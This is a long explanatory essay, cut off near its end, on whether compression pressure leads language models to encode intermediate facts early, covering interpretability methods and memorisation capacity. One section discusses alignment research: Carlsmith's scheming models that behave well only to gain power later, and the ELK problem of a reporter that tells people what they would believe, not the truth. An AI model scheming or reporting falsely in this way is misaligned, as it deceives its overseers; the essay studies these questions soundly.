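# Compression pressure and the organisation of stored facts in language models

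## What it means to store a fact, to encode it early, and to be under pressure to compress

"Who is Bob's mother's boss?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires knowing who Bob's mother is and then who her boss is. Bob's mother, whom the question describes but doesn't name, is called the bridge entity. Large language models can answer some two-hop questions without first writing out the bridge entity's name. In at least some of those cases, the model presumably works out the bridge entity internally.

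The example comes from *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025), which splits such a question into a first entity (Bob), a first relation (mother), a bridge entity (Bob's mother), an attribute (boss) and a solution (for instance, Mary). The question contains only Bob, "mother" and "boss", so the model has to supply the bridge entity and the solution.

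One hypothesis is that training pushes a model towards efficient computation, and that this affects where in the network it works out the bridge entity. Identifying Bob's mother once, near the start of the network's processing, is efficient because every later step that depends on her can use the same result. If so, a model under stronger pressure to compress should work out such intermediate facts earlier. The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test as stated, because "fact", "early" and "compress" each have more than one meaning.

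### How a transformer processes a text

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each one by 1,600 numbers, as nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020) describes. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that might come next.

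Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at "boss" can take in information from "Bob" and "mother". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of these models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate MLPs with retrieving facts and attention with routing information, though they describe this as a tendency.

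Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so for any token

state after layer n = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ).

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that carries the results of each layer's processing to later layers. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Without this persistence, the hypothesis would make little sense, because layer 30 could not use a fact worked out in layer 5.

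Each layer of a standard transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Suppose a model retrieves the identity of Bob's mother at layer 20, but the weights that store the name of her boss are in layer 10. The model cannot "go back", as Johnston and colleagues put it, and may need a second copy of the fact after layer 20. A looped transformer avoids this restriction by running the same block of layers several times, and a model that writes out the mother's name as text avoids it because the name enters the network again at the first layer.

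### Stored facts and encoded facts

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. The network computes its activations, including the residual stream, afresh for each text. A model stores a fact if it holds the fact in its weights, and encodes a fact if the fact is present in its activations while it processes a particular text. For example, a model may store the name of Bob's mother but encode nothing about her while it processes a soup recipe. It may also encode a fact that it does not store, as when the prompt introduces Bob's mother as Alice.

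In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with an experiment. They trained small looped transformers on invented biographies of between 20,000 and 100,000 people and held out a further group. They then compared the activations produced by questions about each group. The activations distinguished the held-out people from one another about as cleanly as they distinguished the people in the training data. Structure that matched the correct birth city, university, degree subject or employer appeared only for the people in the training data. The network therefore encoded whom the question was about in both groups, but had stored facts to retrieve only for the people it was trained on.

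The same experiment found that facts became readable later in processing in models that had memorised more people, although the amount of information readable at the end hardly changed. Checking a model's answer to a question therefore tests whether it stores a fact, but not at what depth the fact became available.

### Two senses of "early"

We can picture the computation as a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. A fact is early in depth if the model encodes it in the first layers, which are the bottom rows. It is early in the text if the model encodes it at a token before the one where it is needed, in a column further to the left.

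A model can encode a fact early in the text without encoding it early in depth, and vice versa. Suppose a story mentions Bob on the first page and a question about his mother's boss appears on the third. The model might encode the mother's identity at the first "Bob", before it is needed, but only in layer 30 of 40, which is early in the text and late in depth. Or it might retrieve her identity only when it reaches the word "mother" in the question, but do so in layer 4. When the question appears without the story, the model has little opportunity to encode her identity early in the text, because nothing before the word "mother" indicates which of Bob's relations is needed, and the second hop begins almost immediately afterwards.

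Because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, encoding a fact early in the text doesn't fully make up for encoding it in a late layer. Attention lets a token read from earlier tokens, but only what the layers below have computed. If the model encodes Bob's mother in layer 30 at the first "Bob", the tokens of the question three pages later can't use that information before layer 31, so the second hop still has to fit into the last ten layers.

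### What "pressure to compress" can mean

Compression pressure is anything in training or architecture that penalises or limits the number of bits a model stores, the size of its weights, the width of its activations or the number of computing steps it takes. A model can be under one of these pressures and hardly be affected by another.

Much of the talk about compression in language models starts from the prediction loss, the quantity that training reduces. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, set out the connection. A token to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits to encode: 1 bit if p was 1/2, 3 bits if p was 1/8, and almost nothing if the model was nearly certain. A whole text costs the sum

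−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − log₂ p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …,

where each term is the cost of one token given those before it. A method known as arithmetic coding comes very close to this length in practice. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, keeps a slice whose width is proportional to the token's probability; a likely text leaves a wide interval, and a few binary digits are enough to point to it. More recent work on compression with language models, such as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), uses the same sum. Averaged over the training data, it is the ordinary training loss. To train a language model is therefore to look for the shortest encoding of its training text.

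But the prediction loss counts only the bits of the text, not the bits of the model. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights), to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. When they added the weights, at two bytes each, the total came to 1,408.9%. For a small transformer with 3.2 million parameters, the two figures were 17.0% and 17.7%. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) writes the full description length as the sum of two terms, the description of the model and the encoding of the data given the model. The prediction loss covers only the second term. It is lower when the model can supply the name of Bob's mother where the text calls for it, but it does not depend on how many weights hold the name or which layer retrieves it. So the loss alone is not a compression pressure in the sense just defined.

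A model is under pressure to compress when its parameters are too few to hold everything in its training data. Johnston and colleagues start from an earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that transformers can memorise up to about 2 bits per parameter after long enough training. Johnston and colleagues' own models reached about 1.6 on simple one-step questions. Picking a birth city out of 200 possibilities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter a model with a million parameters would have room for roughly 260,000 such facts if it stored nothing else. Once the data contain more than the model can hold, every fact it stores twice displaces another. In a model with room to spare, a second copy displaces almost nothing. We therefore can't tell much about this pressure from a model's size unless we also know how much material it had to learn.

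Weight decay shrinks a model's weights a little at every training step, which has nearly the same effect as adding the sum of their squares to the loss. This penalises the size of the weights rather than the information they carry, and a small weight can carry as much information as a large one. Weight decay also need not favour computation in early layers. *interpreting GPT* argues that it encourages a model to spread a computation over as many layers as possible, since several small changes have a lower sum of squares than one large change.

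Activation width is the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and it limits how much the model can encode at one token at a time. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model there are about 100 times as many neurons below as there are dimensions to carry their results. They also found hints that some components clear space by subtracting what others have written to the stream. Keeping a fact encoded uses some of this limited space, however few parameters the model needs to store it. A fact that the model encodes in layer 3 for use in layer 30 takes up space in every layer in between.

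The last pressure is to use fewer computing steps. A standard transformer gets no reward for finishing early, because every input passes through the same number of layers. A blog post from the Poggio Lab at MIT gives the example that "what's 2+2" and a large maze get exactly the same depth of processing. The fixed number of layers sets a limit, and both hops of a two-hop question must fit within it. But a penalty for each step exists only where the design or the training adds one, for instance by letting the network stop once it has an answer and penalising it for every extra pass.

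Shrinking a finished model is different from putting it under pressure to compress while it learns. Pruning removes weights after training, and quantisation stores weights with fewer digits, as when Delétang and colleagues stored each weight in two bytes. Neither can have influenced where the model learned to retrieve its facts, because the learning was already over. A pruned model that still answers two-hop questions is evidence of how much damage its organisation can take. Pruning or quantisation becomes a compression pressure only if training continues under the restriction.

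### Reading facts out of the activations

To find out where a model encodes the identity of Bob's mother, researchers have to read it from long lists of numbers. They use four main methods, all of which can give misleading results.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the identity of the bridge entity, from the activations at one layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with this method. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, which researchers can check by retraining it on randomly shuffled labels and seeing whether it does nearly as well. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In experiments where the training data made a property useless for the model's task, probes could still learn to read that property from the activations.

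The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a ranking of possible next tokens. It needs no training. *interpreting GPT* introduced the method and warned that it reveals only part of what is going on. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two of them, BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

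Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction before the output step to compensate for different layers representing the same thing in different ways. The correction consists of one linear map and one offset per layer, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This training target limits the lens on two-hop questions. The final prediction is about Mary, the boss, so matching it does not specifically train the lens to bring out the mother. Massoli and colleagues fitted their lenses to the correct facts instead, which makes the lenses closer to probes. They caution that when a tuned lens reads more than the model's own output step does, the gap does not measure information missing from the activations, because both start from the same state.

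Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations to produce an answer. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen part with the saved values. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that part carried information about the landmark that the output depends on. Putting activations from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether they are necessary to keep it. The results hold only for the prompts used, and a null result can be misleading because other components sometimes compensate when one is disturbed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*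 (2023) adds that the choice of metric and of corruption method can change the conclusion.

Patching results can also be ambiguous for two-hop questions. Suppose an experimenter copies activations from "Who is Carol's mother's boss?" into the question about Bob, and the answer switches to the boss of Carol's mother. The copied activations may have encoded Carol's mother, or they may have encoded only Carol, leaving the model to look up her mother afterwards. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by copying from a question that reaches the same person by a different relation, as Massoli and colleagues did in their experiments on longer chains. If only the person reached matters, the answer should stay the same.

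So a probe can read a fact that plays no part in the model's answer, and it may also miss a fact that is there. Johnston and colleagues trained models whose storage capacity and pattern of successes on unseen questions both fitted a two-step lookup through the bridge entity, but their probes failed to find that entity. If the models did use such a lookup, they represented the entity in a form that the probes could not read. A failed readout is therefore weak evidence of absence, especially when researchers have tried only one kind of probe.

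### The claims inside the hypothesis

With these terms the hypothesis comes apart into claims that can be true or false separately.

1. The model encodes the bridge entity at all. It could instead store "Bob's mother's boss is Mary" as a single fact, in which case the mother need never appear in the activations.
2. It encodes her early in depth, in the first layers, and not merely at some point before the answer.
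3. Later layers use what the early layers encoded, and they use the same encoding for different purposes: her boss, her birthday, her university. The supposed saving depends on this reuse, and no probe can establish it.
4. Compression pressure is the cause. To show this, researchers have to compare models trained under more and less of one named pressure. Early encoding in a single finished model leaves the cause open.
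5. The various pressures pull in the same direction. They may well not: a shortage of parameters penalises duplicate facts, while a narrow residual stream penalises keeping a fact encoded for long.
6. Something similar holds along the text, so that a model under pressure encodes facts at earlier tokens, before any question calls for them.
7. In its broadest form, the hypothesis extends from particular facts to truth in general: a model that must compress its data would come to encode whether a statement is true, because true statements hang together and are cheaper to represent jointly.

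## The theoretical case for and against early encoding

The case for early encoding is that later steps can reuse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network uses 4 units of some resource to identify Bob's mother, and 0.5 units each time a later step reads the result from the residual stream. Five later steps need her identity to answer questions about her boss, birthday, university, degree and home town. Identifying her once and reading the result five times takes 4 + 5 × 0.5 = 6.5 units, while identifying her separately in each step takes 5 × 4 = 20. If only one step needs her identity, early encoding has no advantage, because it takes 4.5 units and identifying her within that step takes 4.

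In general, if a fact takes c units to work out and r units to read, sharing it among n users saves units when c + nr < nc, or n > c/(c − r). With the numbers above, the threshold is about 1.14, so two users are enough (5 units with sharing, 8 without). If reading took 3 units, sharing would need five users to save anything, and at 4 units or more it never would.

When several steps share a fact, the network has to encode it before the first step that uses it, but sharing gives no reason to encode it any earlier. If the first of the five steps runs in layer 20 of 40, the total is 6.5 units whether the network encodes Bob's mother in layer 3 or in layer 19. A narrow residual stream makes early encoding worse. If keeping the fact encoded adds 0.1 units per layer, the total is 1.6 units higher for layer 3 than for layer 19, and it is lowest when the network encodes the fact immediately before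 the first use. So the reuse argument supports encoding a fact before the steps that use it, which may be quite late in the network. It supports encoding in the first layers only when one of those steps is in a low layer, or when a lot of work has to follow.

The result also depends on what the units measure. Sharing saves parameters, because a standard transformer needs another copy of a fact to retrieve it again at a different depth. It also saves arithmetic operations. It doesn't save sequential steps, because five separate calculations can run in parallel in the same layers. All five users then have their result after 4 steps, compared with 4.5 when the calculation is shared.

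The hypothesis involves two pressures with different effects. A shortage of parameters favours working a fact out once, at whatever depth suits the computations that use it, whereas a shortage of sequential steps favours working it out early, even if that means duplicating work. The two interact in a real network because each layer has limited width, so calculations that don't fit side by side spill over into later layers. Still, evidence that a model shares its intermediate facts is not evidence that it computes them early, or vice versa.

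### What a fixed number of layers rewards

The main objection to the hypothesis is that a standard transformer runs all its layers wherever a fact is encoded. Suppose one network encodes the name of Bob's mother in layer 5, another encodes it in layer 25, and both give "Mary" a probability of 0.9. Their loss on that token is identical, so training does not favour the earlier encoding. Encoding a fact early lowers the loss only if a later step uses the fact to improve a prediction.

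The number of layers limits how late a model can encode an intermediate fact. If the second hop takes 10 layers in a 40-layer model, the model has to finish the first hop by layer 30, and a third hop of the same length would move that limit to layer 20. Any layer before the limit is as good as any other. On this account, a model should encode intermediate facts early when the chain of dependent steps fills most of its depth, and might encode them quite late when the chain is short.

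Some transformers don't run every layer for every token. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) describes two established ways to use less computation on easier tokens, which are predicting from an earlier layer and skipping individual modules or whole layers. It argues for skipping the middle layers, which it considers more likely to be redundant, because early layers turn tokens into more meaningful features and late layers turn features back into tokens. A 40-layer model that skips layers 15 to 25 runs fewer layers but still produces its answer at layer 40. Reducing computation therefore doesn't necessarily make the answer available at an earlier layer. Whether it does depends on which layers the model can skip. Experiments that directly reward early answers use a different intervention.

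One possible reply is that gradient descent might favour fast computation even where speed doesn't affect the loss. Joe Carlsmith considers this in another context in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which is about whether training would produce models that behave well only to gain power later. Such a model has to do extra reasoning before it starts its task. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this could count against it: the extra steps might lower its reward, or training might favour faster models regardless of reward.

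He estimates that in a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input, ten extra steps take up about 0.1% of the computation. He thinks differences this small could easily be lost in the noise if training is not sensitive to small inefficiencies. He is also unsure how the estimate applies to a model that does the extra reasoning in parallel with other useful work. Both doubts also apply to retrieving intermediate facts early. Retrieving the identity of Bob's mother a few layers sooner would save similarly little computation, and the layers that retrieve it can often do other work at the same time.

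Weight decay is a more concrete candidate, because it acts on the weights regardless of the loss on a given token. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the residual stream grows as each layer adds its output, while the outputs themselves start training at about the same size. A late layer therefore changes the stream proportionally less than an early one unless its weights grow, and weight decay discourages such growth. This suggests that an early layer can make the same proportional change with smaller weights. But this advantage may be lost by the time the model uses the fact. Each layer reads the stream rescaled to a standard size, so later layers' outputs dilute a fact written in layer 3. A model might need larger weights to read the fact in layer 30, or might have to strengthen it on the way. It is unclear which effect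 is larger.

If the loss rewards a fact only through the steps that use it, facts that later steps need should appear in early layers, while final answers may appear in late ones. Nothing inside the network depends on a final answer such as "Mary", so it can appear in the last layers without raising the loss. Likewise, a fact needed at later tokens has to appear in a layer early enough for the remaining layers to use it there, but a fact needed only for the current prediction doesn't.

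Csordás and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. On ten grade-school maths problems, they skipped one layer for all tokens up to a chosen position and measured how much the computation changed at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the first half had a clear effect, but skipping one in the second half had hardly any, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered a good deal for predicting the current token. The researchers conclude that the second half refines the current prediction and does not compute "reusable subresults".

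The architecture explains only part of this pattern. A change in layer 70 can reach later tokens only through the ten layers above it, but the effect drops near the middle of the network, where about 40 layers remain. Still, the pattern is weak evidence for compression pressure, because a model with spare parameters would also have to place its shared results below the layers that use them.

The deadline account also predicts that longer chains should start earlier or run deeper, but the evidence on this conflicts. Csordás and colleagues tested the prediction and found no sign of it. The depth at which layers mattered did not vary with the number of hops in a question, and in arithmetic problems the numbers needed for later steps were no more important in later layers than the other numbers. If the model were working through the steps in order, the numbers for the last step should have stayed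 important through more layers than the others.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) got a partly different result with a more controlled task in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. Their prompts were short family stories that state a chain of two or more relations ("Stella is the wife of Kenneth. Gregory is Stella's son.") and end just before the word for the relation between the first person and the last. They changed one relation in the story, then used activation patching to find the layers at which information about it had moved towards the final token. In pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters, longer chains generally went with earlier processing of the changed relation, as the deadline account predicts. After further training on the task, done in a way that preserved their general language ability, smaller models also started to combine information earlier when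 the chain was longer. The relation words became readable only about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

Curth and colleagues attribute the difference partly to measurement, because they studied a single answer token while the earlier work averaged over all the tokens of longer answers. In their experiment, a longer chain also makes a longer prompt, so text length may account for part of the shift. The story also states every relation, so the experiment shows when a model combines encoded facts but not when it retrieves stored ones.

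### Looking a fact up or simulating a person

In the AI alignment literature, the closest thing to the reuse argument comes from a problem about honesty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A burglar might tamper with the camera so that the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor may have inferred this tampering in order to predict the footage. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

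People can supply correct training answers only for cases they understand, and two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that representation into a human answer. For instance, if the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those variables for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. When the burglar's tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

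Since the training answers fit both the simulator and the translator, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising computation to favour the translator. The simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even one question, whereas the translator only has to look something up. At first this seems to fail for large predictors. The simulator's computation stays constant because a person's model of the world has a fixed size, but almost any lookup might take a lot of computation in a predictor with 10¹³ variables. As predictors grew, the simulator would eventually need less computation than the translator.

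Reusing the predictor's work might make the translator competitive with the simulator. A person's model of the world still contains inferences too hard to carry out perfectly, so the simulator can always do better by computing more. The predictor has already done the corresponding work to make its predictions, and the translator can start from the results. In the example about Bob's mother, the predictor has used the 4 units, and the translator uses only 0.5. The benefit could grow as the predictor improves, because the translator would have more finished work to reuse.

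Christiano and colleagues' counterexample to their own idea is that the training questions may be too easy for the penalty to matter. If a person's inferences about the questions are easy, simulating the person is easy too, and the translator gains no advantage. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either. For example, neither the translator nor the simulator could decode an encrypted message, so including one would favour neither. The penalty would work only with training questions that are hard for the simulator, answerable by the translator, and not open to some easier shortcut. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and thought this idea more promising than their earlier ones.

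A related proposal in the same report does concern depth, because it penalises the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads. This is similar to attaching a reporter at every layer and preferring those at lower layers. A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, discourages it from reading the raw input and redoing the predictor's work. The hope is that the predictor computes what happened before it computes how things will appear to a person. Suppose a burglar uses a fake screen to hide the theft of the diamond from the camera, and the screen rips an hour later. A predictor that simulates events in order computes that the diamond is gone when it simulates the theft, but it has to simulate another hour to determine whether a person watching the video will notice.

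A predictor can also compute what a person will believe before it computes what happens. Suppose the burglar first rigs the camera so that no clue could ever appear, and will go ahead only if the theft is undetectable. Once the predictor has processed the tampering, it can determine what a person will believe, while the theft itself is still undecided. A reporter that favours early activations would then give the false answer. Whether the truth or the person's belief can be computed first therefore depends on the situation.

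Both proposals assume that the predictor contains facts worth reusing. They don't show that it encodes them in early layers, and they put no pressure on it to do so, because the penalties apply to the reporter. The assumption can also fail, as the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrate. Several entrants in its contest proposed making the reporter rely on a small, fixed set of activations for each question. The counterexample is a predictor that keeps a running list of claims about the world in some internal language. A claim's position in the list depends on what else the predictor detected and in what order, so no fixed set of activations reliably contains it. Such a predictor could still reuse its facts if its later steps could search the list, but a probe trained on one position in one layer would miss them.

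Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping only what is needed to answer people's questions. But the most compact encoding might describe the world as a person would believe it to be, errors included, because it could then discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether any system could compute such an encoding with a reasonable amount of computation. Still, compressing activations to match human answers need not preserve the truth.

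### The speed prior

In this debate, a prior is a preference among possible models that applies before anyone compares them with the data. A speed prior favours models that compute their answers quickly. The name comes from Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002). Solomonoff's theory of prediction favours data that short programs can produce, and Schmidhuber objected that it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

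Writers on alignment have since used the name for several different measures. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) distinguishes the length of a program, the number of steps it runs on an average input, and the number of gates and wires in an equivalent electronic circuit. A further measure is the circuit's depth, the longest path from an input to an output. Sharing one result among five users reduces total running time and circuit size but not depth. It hardly changes program length, because a program can call the same subroutine five times without containing five copies of it.

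In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger weighs the case for such preferences and is tentatively sceptical. His first objection is that a strong enough penalty on time favours a lookup table, which stores every answer and computes nothing. For two-hop questions, the table would store each answer as a single fact, so strong enough speed pressure removes the bridge entity. A shortage of parameters has the opposite effect, because storing single facts and combining them takes less space than storing every answer. With 1,000 people and 10 relations among them, 10,000 single facts are enough to answer all 100,000 two-hop questions, whereas the table needs an entry for each question.

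Lookup tables are also useless for anything they don't contain, and Hubinger describes a milder shortcut with the same weakness, in which a model is trained on balls bouncing in a box and nearly all the collisions happen between close neighbours. A fast model would check only neighbouring pairs, so it would fail once the balls began to mix. A simple model would keep working because it applies one rule to every pair, though it would take longer to run. Hubinger counters that more varied training data, with plenty of mixing, might remove the problem.

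To exclude lookup tables, the prior needs a term for simplicity as well as speed. Hubinger's second objection is that adding simplicity brings back the original problem with the reporters, because the direct translator may be much more complicated than the human simulator. He considered many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but found none that worked without a simplicity term. Someone also has to choose the weight of each term, and arguing that a suitable balance exists doesn't establish what it is. Using circuit size avoids that choice, because the number of gates measures both description length and the amount of computation, but Hubinger saw no particular reason to think it strikes the right balance.

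Carlsmith's third objection, raised in a discussion of deceptive models, concerns memory. Such a model spends time working out that it should do what its trainers want, so a speed penalty should count against it. But if it can store that conclusion, the penalty applies only to the time needed to look it up. The same reasoning weakens the case for sharing intermediate facts. Suppose a network uses 0.5 units to retrieve the identity of Bob's mother from its weights, and the same amount to read it from the residual stream. Five separate retrievals then take 2.5 units, while one retrieval followed by five reads takes 3. The reuse argument is therefore strongest for results that take real work to derive and weakest for memorised facts. Carlsmith also notes that a cached conclusion may take up parameters of its own, in which case the model saves time by using more memory.

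The replies to Hubinger's post discuss which kind of speed he means. One commenter accepts his point about lookup tables for programs but rejects it for circuit depth. A circuit can pick one entry out of n by halving the candidates at each level, so a table needs a depth of about log₂ n, or 20 levels for a million entries. A circuit that only checks whether a number is odd needs a small constant depth, because it reads a single digit, so a depth penalty would favour it over the table. Hubinger answers that realistic tasks need more depth than a table does, in which case the penalty would still favour the table.

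The exchange matters for transformers because their layers are much more like levels of a circuit than steps of a program. If answering a two-hop question through the bridge entity takes two sequential lookups and recalling a memorised answer takes one, a depth penalty favours the memorised answer, as Hubinger's argument implies. The commenter's exception covers functions that need less depth than any lookup table, and chains of facts about people are unlikely to be among them.

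The same commenter suggested measuring speed under physical constraints, where wires take up space and signals take time to travel. Large tables are then slow because their entries have to be far apart. In three dimensions, the time to reach one of n entries grows with the cube root of n, which is 100 for a million entries, or with the square root if heat limits how densely the parts can be packed. Such a measure would tend to favour two simple circuits over one complex circuit of nearly the same total size, and the commenter's untested intuition was that it would be better at breaking problems into parts. That would suit the hypothesis, since a bridge entity results from breaking a question into parts. But distance between layers makes no such difference in a transformer, where layer 30 can read what layer 3 wrote as easily as what layer 29 wrote.

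A separate dispute concerned model size. Hubinger cited double descent, a pattern in which test performance gets worse as models approach the smallest size that fits the training data exactly, and improves again beyond it. Choosing the smallest model that fits would therefore mean choosing the size with the worst test performance. Another commenter replied that these experiments vary the width of the network, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Hubinger allows for this in his own post. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so designers could penalise depth heavily without losing much performance. This would pack computations into fewer layers without adding any incentive to share results.

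That commenter also doubted that we can learn much about networks trained by gradient descent from preferences over programs, and thought that a circuit's probability at random initialisation matters most. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, training barely creates new features, and a circuit that is rare at the start has almost no influence on the output, however fast or simple it is. Practical networks are finite and do learn new features, so they match this limit only loosely. But the point also applies to the reuse argument. A network might be much more efficient if it worked out Bob's mother once and shared the result, but training might still never find that arrangement.

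## Counting bits to tell whether a fact is stored once or twice

A network that needs the same fact at two depths may have to store it twice, and the second copy takes up room in the weights. Researchers can look for the extra copy by measuring how much a model has memorised and comparing that with its number of parameters. They don't have to find the fact in the activations, so the method can be informative even where probes fail.

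### Measuring what a model has memorised

The measurement needs invented data, because the experimenter has to know exactly how much there is to learn. Suppose a dataset assigns each of 10,000 people a birth city at random from a list of 200. At 7.64 bits per city, the dataset has an entropy of about 76,400 bits. Nothing else about a person predicts the city, so a model can only get it right by memorising it. If the trained model still has an average loss of 1 bit per city, it has memorised the other 66,400 bits. In general,

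memorised bits = entropy of the dataset − loss that remains after training,

with the loss summed over all the facts. Dividing by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter. A model that guesses evenly among the 200 cities has memorised nothing. A model that has narrowed each person down to two equally likely cities gets credit for 6.64 bits per person, even though half its answers are wrong.

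The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models based on GPT-2 on the biographies of up to 10 million invented people. A person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun come to about 47.6 bits. The model also has to learn which names exist. Choosing 100,000 names out of 160 million possible ones adds about log₂ 1,600, or 10.6 bits, per name, so the data for 100,000 people comes to roughly 5.8 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fill about 2.9 million parameters.

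Allen-Zhu and Li counted the loss only on tokens that state names and facts, because a model can learn to predict the stock phrases of a biography without learning anything about the person. They also proved that the weights must contain at least roughly as many bits as this calculation gives. The proof averages over random datasets, since someone could build any single dataset into the architecture and need no trained weights.

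When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so storing a rare fact, or a second copy of it, takes about twice as many parameters as storing a common one.

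### Why estimates of capacity differ

A later estimate is nearly twice as high. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. They increased the number of sequences until the memorised total stopped rising, and took the maximum as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision raised capacity only slightly. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94.

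Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the earlier figure of 2 bits per parameter from the loss, as Morris and colleagues did with theirs, although Morris and colleagues describe it as an estimate from quantisation. Allen-Zhu and Li quantised their models only afterwards, and found that storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, while 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The difference between the two papers' figures therefore probably comes from the data and the training. In a random sequence every token counts towards the total, whereas a model trained on biographies also uses capacity to learn the sentences around the facts, which are not counted. Neither paper isolates the cause. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, treats the two figures as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

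Some models fall outside even that range. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer transformers that had to memorise one random label for each four-token input. They found that these models stored only about 0.785 bits per parameter.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity is proportional to size. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The smallest width at which a model got every fact right grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the earlier, proportional results to short training and limited tuning.

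However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a starting vector for each token. Each entity in their experiments has its own token, so the table grows with the number of facts. The bits needed to store random facts grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. The remaining weights grow much more slowly, so at a fixed precision they eventually cannot hold all the facts, and the table must hold an increasing share. The result is therefore compatible with a limit on bits per parameter for the model as a whole. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no such growing table, because every name was made up of tokens from a fixed set of about 3,300.

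All these figures are also lower bounds on what the architecture could hold, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient weights. To tell whether a model stores its facts once or twice, researchers need a capacity measured on the same architecture with the same training, because a twofold difference between published estimates is as large as the effect they are looking for.

### Three ways to answer a two-hop question

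Johnston and colleagues applied the method to two-hop questions. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people and 4 properties (birth city, birth date, employer and university). The relations were random, so Bob's mother need not have Bob as a child. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, mostly with 4 layers, until the loss had almost stopped falling, typically after about 10 million steps. The training data contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, and the one-hop questions covered every fact.

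A model could store the answer to every two-hop question, such as "Who is the boss of Bob's mother?", separately. It could instead keep two copies of the table of single facts, one in lower layers to find Bob's mother and one in higher layers to find her boss. The most compact algorithm uses one table for both hops, but a standard transformer can't return to a layer it has already passed.

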